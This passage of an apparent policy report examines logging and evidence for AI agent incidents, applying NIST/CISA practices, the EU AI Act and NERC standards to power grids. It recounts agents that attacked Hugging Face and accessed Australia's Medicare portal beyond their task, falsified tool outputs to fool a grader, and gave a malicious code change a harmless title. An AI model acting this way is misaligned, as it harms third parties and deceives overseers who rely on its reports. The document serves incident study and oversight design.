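The published figure of "over 70,000" is therefore a cautious rounding. Another 75,169 entries fitted no category, and METR thinks most were stray pieces of files. Counting every entry as a message would have given a total of more than a million.

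The figure of 1,200 agents closely matches the count of 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the board. Of these, 1,074 came from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells. The count is fairly reliable because it came from a text search that anyone with the files could repeat.

The count of 700 agents depends on how participation is defined. GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and flagged agents that had attacked Hugging Face or done something clearly useful to the attack, such as searching for exposed credentials. Some of these agents may have taken part only briefly, and a stricter definition would give a lower count from the same records.

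METR had little choice but to use a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the 1,300 transcripts. Even if each contained only a million tokens, a person reading 400 tokens a minute would need about 27 working years, and many transcripts were several times longer. But the model made mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled it, because other copies of the same model had joined the attack.

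### Missing times and altered outputs

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock, for instance in the reply from a website. If the agent saw time $t_a$ at step $a$ and $t_b$ at step $b$, the estimate for a step $k$ between them is

$$\hat{t}_k = t_a + \frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a).$$

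This formula assumes that every step takes equally long. Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:20 at step 140. The formula puts step 110 at 14:05. If the agent had spent the first 15 minutes waiting for one simulation, step 110 would have happened at about 14:16.

METR tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to occur close together. Errors of a few minutes hardly affect an account of a four-day attack, but on a power grid they could make it impossible to tell whether an agent proposed a switching action before or after a line tripped.

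The agents' test computers sometimes reverted to an earlier state, which erased recent steps from the transcript and from the agent's own memory. METR estimates that this erased 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from erased activity and survived because the board was on a different system.

The agents had also falsified some of the tool outputs recorded in their transcripts. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. One command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The agents wanted to deceive an automated grader that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

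OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. Neither its report nor METR's explains why their findings differ. OpenAI may mean that no agent changed a log after the event, and METR found no successful case of that either. A log can also be wrong because an output was already false when the software recorded it. A second record, such as a solver's own log, could expose this separate problem.

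A large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR suspects that an outside process ended them but doesn't know which one. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained enough control of the store to delete messages fairly easily, though METR thinks they probably didn't change much.

### The Medicare portal

A second case shows the importance of the affected system's records. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to the online portal that the government agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI discovered this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

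The developer and the agency would normally hold different parts of the evidence:

| Question | What OpenAI's records could show | What the portal's logs could show |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted, and why? | The model, its instructions and its written reasoning | An account or network address, possibly belonging to an intermediary |
| What did the agent request? | The requests it issued | The requests that arrived |
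| What did it obtain? | The data that reached its transcript | The data that the portal sent, if it logs its replies |
| Did it change anything? | Its attempts | The changes that the portal made |
| Where did the data go next? | Later steps in the transcript, including copies | Nothing |
| Did anyone else get in the same way? | Other OpenAI agents at most | Any visitor who used the same route |

Investigators learn most by comparing an agent's transcript with the portal's log. Suppose the transcript contained 40 requests and the log contained 55 from the same address. The transcript might have lost 15 requests, as some transcripts did in the Hugging Face case, or another agent might have made them. If OpenAI had only the transcript, it would report 40 requests to the government and believe that was all of them.

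The delay could have made this comparison impossible. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* notes that organisations typically keep such logs for 90 days. If the portal followed that practice, its entries for 18 June would have expired on 16 September, six days after OpenAI's report. US grid companies must keep disturbance recordings retrievable for ten days, and under that rule the evidence could have been gone by the end of June.

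If an outside agent entered a grid operator's systems, the operator would have only its own logs until the developer came forward. If the operator had hired the agent, it would have the SCADA archive, but the supplier might hold the records of what the agent observed and how it reasoned. The test of vendor independence should reveal this dependence. It makes sense for the operator to keep security logs for at least a year, since it can't control how quickly a developer notices its own agent's mistakes.

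### Reasoning text as evidence

The agents' written reasoning was the only kind of record that the developer alone had. METR used it to address questions that a list of actions leaves open. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Hugging Face's logs could show that the agent had attacked the company, but not that it had identified the attack as outside its task. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment. It also found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but found none that did.

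The agents' motives are harder to establish. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their test tasks, while METR believes they mainly wanted to find out how the automated grader worked. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as showing an interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It identified the grader as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and the two motives overlap so much that both explanations have some support. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the technical account from Hugging Face, the affected company, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring what it could do.

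Reasoning text has an advantage over an explanation requested afterwards because the agent writes it while working. These agents tried to falsify their actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the grader to read it. An agent that expected people to read its reasoning might be more guarded.

What an agent writes is better evidence than what it leaves out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent which knows it is breaking the rules says so in half of all cases, while an agent which doesn't know writes something similar in 1% of cases. Finding such a sentence multiplies the odds that the agent knew by

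$$\frac{0.50}{0.01} = 50.$$

Finding no such sentence multiplies the odds of guilt by $0.50/0.99$, or about a half, so its absence is only weak evidence of innocence. METR's finding that agents rarely wrote about deceiving people is therefore weak evidence that they rarely did so. One agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code the harmless-sounding title "Draft: CI diagnostics", which was deceptive whether or not its reasoning mentioned deception. The model-generated summary of the episode for METR didn't clearly describe the change as malicious.

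In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become harder to monitor. In the example, if agents that know they are breaking the rules now say so in only 5% of cases, silence multiplies the odds that an agent knew by $0.95/0.99 = 0.96$, which makes it almost useless as evidence. This is a problem for OpenAI because closer monitoring of its models' reasoning is one of the main remedies in its August report.

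For grid operators, the change affects study agents built on language models. The records of numerical switching controllers are unaffected because these controllers produce no reasoning text.

### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, the US national standards institute (NIST), signals intelligence agency (NSA) and cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. It calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for the technology, and uses the term for ordinary agents as well as very advanced ones.

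Several of the practices deal with evidence and monitoring, and the National Law Review summarises them. They correspond closely to the difficulties in the OpenAI cases:

| Practice | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep monitors and logs where agents cannot interfere with them | Agents falsified tool outputs in at least 96 transcripts |
| Retain time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that allow others to reconstruct actions and reasoning | METR had to estimate the time of nearly every action |
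| Preserve model weights, earlier versions and test environments | OpenAI encrypted the main model and restricted access to it, so METR could not run it |
| Have people verify key facts, and have models from another family cross-check them | METR relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack |
| Notify affected parties and share timelines and transcripts with them | The Australian government heard from OpenAI after 84 days |

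The agencies also want developers to keep rejected actions and tool calls, as far as an investigation needs them. On a grid, these would include switching actions that a safety check blocked. The agencies say monitoring should cover the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network. They also say developers should plant decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area, and should assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor. This last warning matters if a language model reads the logs, because text written by one agent can influence another.

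Before restarting, a developer should check that its new controls would have caught the incident, for example by running the new monitors on the recorded trajectory to see whether they raise an alarm. Unlike replaying the agent's decision, this test works even if the agent would never behave in exactly the same way again.

It is less clear how far the practices apply to a power company. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they "may also apply to deployers". But in its press release, the NSA (2026) urges all organisations that use the technology to adopt them. The document lists unauthorised control of physical actuators as an example of an incident, which would cover an agent that opened a breaker without permission. But agents as it defines them typically contain a generative model, so a numerical switching controller may not qualify.

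The definition also excludes actions that an attacker caused by planting instructions in the agent's input. An operator can tell these actions from the agent's own misconduct only if the operator has kept a record of exactly what the agent observed, so it has to collect this evidence before it knows whether the practices apply.

### Affected parties and NIST's log guidance

The TechRadar article criticises the agencies for writing almost entirely for AI developers. It says four developers disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The author is co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, which sells threat detection and incident response for cloud systems and would benefit if more companies paid to monitor those systems.

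The article's main point about evidence is still sound. The practices' list of monitoring layers omits accounts and access tokens, which agents use to act on other people's systems. The article advises companies to give every agent its own account, keep the receiving system's logs out of the agent's reach, and check the agent's description of its actions. A grid operator following this advice would give each agent its own SCADA account, so that its commands can be told apart from those of staff and other software.

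The document tells developers to notify victims and share transcripts, so the criticism goes too far in suggesting that it ignores them. But it does not tell victims which logs to keep until they are notified. The December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology does address infrastructure operators, but it appeared before the Medicare case came to light.

NIST may fill part of the gap. MeriTalk reports that, after a workshop with more than 400 participants, the institute plans to revise its main guidance on incident response and examine how logging should change for AI. That work could lead to an update of SP 800-92, its log management guide, or to additional material on provenance, model life-cycle events and forensic evidence. Participants said that stored prompts and outputs help investigators but can also expose sensitive information. The plan has no deadlines, so operators that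 buy agents before the revision will have to write their own logging requirements into contracts.

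## The EU AI Act's logging duties and the guidance for operational technology

The practices US agencies published in October 2026 are voluntary, so a grid operator has to negotiate for the records it wants. The EU AI Act will make automatic logs compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk. But it doesn't list what a grid agent's log should contain, and some grid agents will fall outside the high-risk class.

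### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The EU adopted the Act in June 2024 and planned to apply the high-risk rules for infrastructure from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them less than a week before that date. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Briefings by two other law firms, Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) and McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, give the new dates:

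| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, including those in electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Stand-alone systems that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030 |

According to McCann FitzGerald, the rules do not cover a system that a private company already uses before December 2027 unless its design changes significantly. A controller deployed in November 2027 could run for years without being subject to the logging duties. Retraining makes this exemption hard to apply. Diao and colleagues updated their voltage controllers twice a week, and a supplier could argue that new weights do not change the design. It is also unclear whether a state-owned grid company counts as a public authority.

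### When a grid agent is high-risk

The amended text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 6 classes a system as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that annex covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

Under the Act, a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure may endanger them. The Omnibus added an exception for systems that serve only non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, automation or user assistance. The exception doesn't apply if a malfunction would endanger health and safety, even if the supplier calls the product an optimiser.

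Another exception, in Article 6(3), covers Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person's assessment. A supplier that relies on this exception must document its reasoning before the sale, register the system and show the documentation to national authorities on request.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI*, published in May 2026, give a narrower reading of point 2. As McCann FitzGerald summarises them, a safety component has to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity directly, and the company using it has to be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at a national grid company but not at a small local one. The company does not have to tell its supplier about the designation,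 but it can ask for a high-risk-compliant product in its tender. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples for electricity grids:

| AI system | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | High-risk |
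| Detects anomalies in grid data for staff to check | Not high-risk |
| Warns staff of a likely outage, so that they can switch loads | Not high-risk |
| Forecasts imbalances, for instance every 15 minutes | Not high-risk, although errors can affect grid stability |

The two anomaly detectors are almost the same product. Both search operating data and leave the decision to staff. A supplier could probably move its detector from one class to the other by rewriting the description of its purpose.

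A switching controller that sends commands to breakers by itself is very probably high-risk, because opening the wrong coupler can overload a line and start a series of disconnections that cuts off hospitals and homes. The Commission treats software that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk but not software that only analyses traffic flow, which supports this reading. Protective relays would still disconnect an overloaded line, but they probably don't exempt the controller, because they protect the equipment rather than the customers who lose power when several lines disconnect. The Commission does exclude a maintenance tool for gas pipelines partly because existing safety systems keep working independently, but that tool only predicts maintenance needs.

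A controller that only makes proposals, like the one in the 14:05 example, is harder to classify. The outage-warning example suggests that it is not high-risk, because that system "does not act on itself". The anomaly-detector example suggests that it is, because that system is high-risk even though it also only supports decisions by staff. The Act's definition seems to support classifying the controller as high-risk. Staff accepted the 14:05 proposal within three minutes, and a bad proposal that they accept has the same effect on the grid as a bad command. The Article 6(3) exception would do little to help the supplier, because it is for systems that do not materially influence decisions.

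A language-model assistant that runs grid studies usually falls outside point 2, because conventional solvers calculate its results, engineers review them, and the connection may be months away. Some studies are closer to operations, such as the earlier maintenance study, in which an old grid file made line B look overloaded. If the file had instead given a limit that was too high, the planner could have approved work that left line B exposed to overload. Control-room staff would probably notice the problem before the work began, so the link to physical harm is indirect. If the assistant isn't a safety component, its supplier doesn't have to document why, because that duty covers only systems on the Annex III list.

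A system's class can also change after purchase. A utility that connects its study assistant to live breakers changes the assistant's intended purpose and takes on the supplier's legal duties under Article 25. The original supplier must then share technical documentation and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers may not turn the product into a high-risk system. A utility should look for such a clause before buying.

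### What Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) require

The Act divides most duties between a provider and a deployer. The provider develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer uses it. A grid operator that builds and runs its own controller has both sets of duties.

Article 12 is a rule about design. A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events have to be relevant to at least one of three tasks:

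- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- the provider's monitoring of the system after sale
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A grid agent's observation would count as "input data" under the Act, but Article 12 does not expressly require anyone to log it. A supplier could record only the 14:05 proposal, the approval and the command, and claim to have logged the relevant events. An investigator with only that log could not tell whether line B tripped because of a frozen meter or because the safety check covered too short a period.

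Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. The minimum is longer if the system's purpose calls for it, and other EU or national law can set a different period. Six months would have covered the 84 days between the access to Australia's Medicare portal and OpenAI's report to the government. But that period is too short for a study assistant, because an error in a connection study may have no effect until engineers build the connection.

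Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on sale. Three years after a decision, an authority could obtain a full description of the controller but find that the log of the decision no longer exists.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the authorities. The definition includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A blackout that staff reverse within a day might not meet that wording, though it would count if it caused a death or serious property damage. A grid operator should therefore save its logs before deciding whether an event meets the legal definition.

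### Who controls the logs when the supplier hosts the agent

Providers and deployers have to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and the Act does not define control. In its ordinary sense, the phrase would probably divide the duties as follows:

| Where the agent runs | Logs the supplier must keep | Logs the grid operator must keep |
|---|---|---|
| On the grid operator's computers | Any copies it receives | All of them |
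| On the supplier's servers, without export | All of them | Probably none |
| On the supplier's servers, with a daily export | All of them | The exported copies |
| On the supplier's servers, using another company's language model | Its own logs, but perhaps not the model company's | Any exported copies |

A contract could change this by giving the grid operator the right to download or delete the logs. The operator would then arguably control them even while they are on the supplier's servers. No court has yet ruled on either reading under the new rules.

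If the supplier hosts the agent and offers no way to export its logs, the grid operator could comply with Article 26(6) and still have no logs. Articles 19 and 26(6) do not require the supplier to give its customer a copy. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, "where relevant", how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs, but this is weaker than a right to receive them. Authorities, however, can use a reasoned request under Article 21 to obtain the logs that the supplier controls.

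The last row of the table applies to most agents built on language models. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its models and tools, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This agreement could cover the stored prompts and exact model version, but the grid operator is not a party to it. An operator that wants vendor independence therefore has to ask for export rights in its own contract with the provider and make sure the provider can obtain the model company's records.

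### The two draft standards

Technical standards could supply some of the detail that Article 12 leaves out. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging by AI systems, and EN 18229-1 is a European standard that refers to it and connects its contents to the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the European programme creates a "presumption of conformity", under which authorities presume that a provider following the standard has met the corresponding legal duty.

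Neither the international standard on AI system logging nor the European standard EN 18229-1 was final in September 2026. National bodies voted on a draft of the international standard between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). By June 2026 it had reached the final-draft stage, while EN 18229-1 had reached the enquiry stage, at which national bodies comment on a European draft. In late 2026, DIN, the German standards institute, still listed the international standard as a project on its *Artificial intelligence* page. The duties do not apply until December 2027, but suppliers designing products now have to work from drafts.

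VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrical engineering association, describes the contents of both drafts. The table sets out what they specify and what a provider would still have to decide:

| Question | What the drafts specify | What remains for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| When should the system log? | During operation, automated monitoring and human intervention | Which events matter for this product |
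| What should it log? | Details of errors and how the system handled them, with times and component identifiers | How much of the agent's observation to store |
| In what format? | A sample data structure | The actual fields and file format |
| For how long? | Long-term storage of logs that the law requires | Whether to keep anything else |
| Who has access? | A requirement for rules on reading, writing and deleting | The people and companies that get access |

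All three triggers would apply to the switching example. The proposal is part of operation, the safety check is automated monitoring, and the approval is a human intervention. The emphasis on errors is less suitable for learned agents. The study assistant that loaded an old grid file worked without any software fault, so there was no error code to record. The controller that received a reading of 800 amperes from a frozen meter also worked normally. A log could cover the error-handling list and still omit the data that would explain either decision.

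Providers make most of the remaining choices through risk assessment. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the international standard as intended for use with a risk management system, and EN 18229-1 includes requirements for using risk management to choose which events to log. Depending on how careful a provider is, it could therefore decide to log every observation or only alarms and error codes. The standards may still help an auditor, who can ask for the assessment and check whether the provider considered faults such as false measurements.

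### Guidance for control systems

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and eight partner agencies is more specific about what to log. It advises infrastructure owners to log an AI system's inputs and outputs. In its predictive maintenance example, the audit trail contains all of the system's operating data, including timestamps, inputs and outputs. An operator following this example for a switching controller would store the observation that Article 12 doesn't mention. The guidance creates no legal duty, though, so a supplier can ignore it unless a customer asks for compliance.

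The agencies also want logs to identify the AI separately from people and ordinary machines. The IEC 61850 command format only partly allows this, because it would put a learned agent in the same category, automatic functions, as a simple voltage regulator. The grid operator would have to name the agent in the accompanying identifier.

CISA and its partners warn that current AI standards are mostly for office IT. Control systems are often older, use less standardised data and have strict time limits. Their guidance therefore recommends moving data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent route back in. If the data go to office networks, they should pass through a temporary store that the owner audits. A grid operator could use this store to keep its own copy of the data sent to the agent. The copy would be outside the supplier's software, but it would not show any later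 scaling or selection by that software.

The agencies suggest that buyers ask whether a product can run on site without a constant internet connection, where the supplier hosts its models, and whether the owner can switch off the AI features. They also advise that cloud contracts cover audit capabilities. Language models, they write, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. An operator that follows this advice will have few language-model agents that the Act classes as high-risk and requires to keep logs.

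### The Singapore Consensus and NERC's security standards

Logging becomes harder to organise when several companies supply agents for one task. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) address this in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of AI safety research priorities that followed an international meeting that May. They divide the work as follows:

| Who | Logging task |
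|---|---|
| Agent developer | Build logging that covers inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including rejected plans, and let users inspect it |
| Deployer | Adapt the logging to its own operations, protect the logs, make them tamper-evident and set up alerts |
| Whoever runs the orchestration layer | Keep the records consistent across agents and companies |

The orchestration layer is the software that starts agents and passes work between them. Suppose a utility's planning agent asks one supplier's agent for a demand forecast and sends the answer to another supplier's study agent. Each supplier could have a complete log of its own part, but an investigator could connect the two logs only if both used the same task number. If the utility runs the planning agent, it is responsible for assigning that number. The AI Act's logging articles have no comparable rule, and assign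 the duty to keep logs to whoever controls them.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic recording, but it doesn't mention tamper evidence, and an "appropriate" level of traceability may fall well short of what is needed to fully reconstruct an agent's decisions. Bengio and colleagues are therefore too generous to the EU's rules when they conclude that regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough for such a reconstruction.

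North America's compulsory rules on security logs were not written with AI agents in mind. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection standard CIP-007-6 requires owners of the most important control systems to log successful logins, failed access attempts and detected malicious code, and generally to keep these records for 90 days. It doesn't list an agent's observations, proposals or rejected actions. CIP-010 requires a baseline record of installed software and its versions, which should cover the agent's program, but a new weights file could be missed if the company treats it as data. NERC revises these standards periodically, so owners should check which versions are in force.

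A grid company could therefore comply with the security standards and know who logged in at 14:00, but have no record of why the agent proposed opening the coupler at 14:05.

### Flexible duties or fixed minimum fields

The case for the EU's flexible approach is that Annex III covers very different products. A pressure sensor in a waterworks may produce one number at a time, while a study assistant may read 40,000 tokens before each answer. A single list of fields would require too little logging for the assistant or too much for the sensor. Fixed lists also become outdated, as CIP-007-6 shows, and a company that has filled in every required field has little reason to record more.

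But a flexible duty requires the supplier to predict which events will matter. The observation behind a routine switching action may look unimportant until a line trips an hour later, when it is too late to record it. Suppliers would also make different predictions. After similar failures at two grid companies, one log might contain every observation and the other only commands and alarms, though both suppliers claimed to comply. Regulators could not compare the failures, and neither company would have known when it bought the system what the log would record.

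When a log has fixed fields, software can immediately detect an incomplete entry. NERC's rules for disturbance recorders take this approach and set a minimum sampling rate that investigators can rely on. But the choice of fields matters a great deal, and none of the twelve mandatory fields in the Agent Audit Trail draft records what the agent observed.

For grid agents, a short list of compulsory log fields, combined with a risk assessment to decide what else to log, seems better than either approach alone. The separate agent record suggested earlier to accompany exchanged grid models already has most of the necessary fields. The compulsory list would add the time, the agent's identity and the result of the safety check. If an observation is too large or sensitive for the log, the log could hold its hash and storage location instead.

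This list would suit both a numerical controller and a language-model agent, although their observations would look very different. Storage is not a serious obstacle for either. Any additions, such as full simulation results or reasoning text, would then depend on the risk assessment.

The Act already sets minimum log fields for one use, biometric systems, which is a precedent for setting them for the grid. The sample data structure in ISO/IEC 24970 could be a starting point for the grid version. Large grid companies could also put the same list of fields in their tenders now, which would give suppliers a reason to build one log format for all of them.
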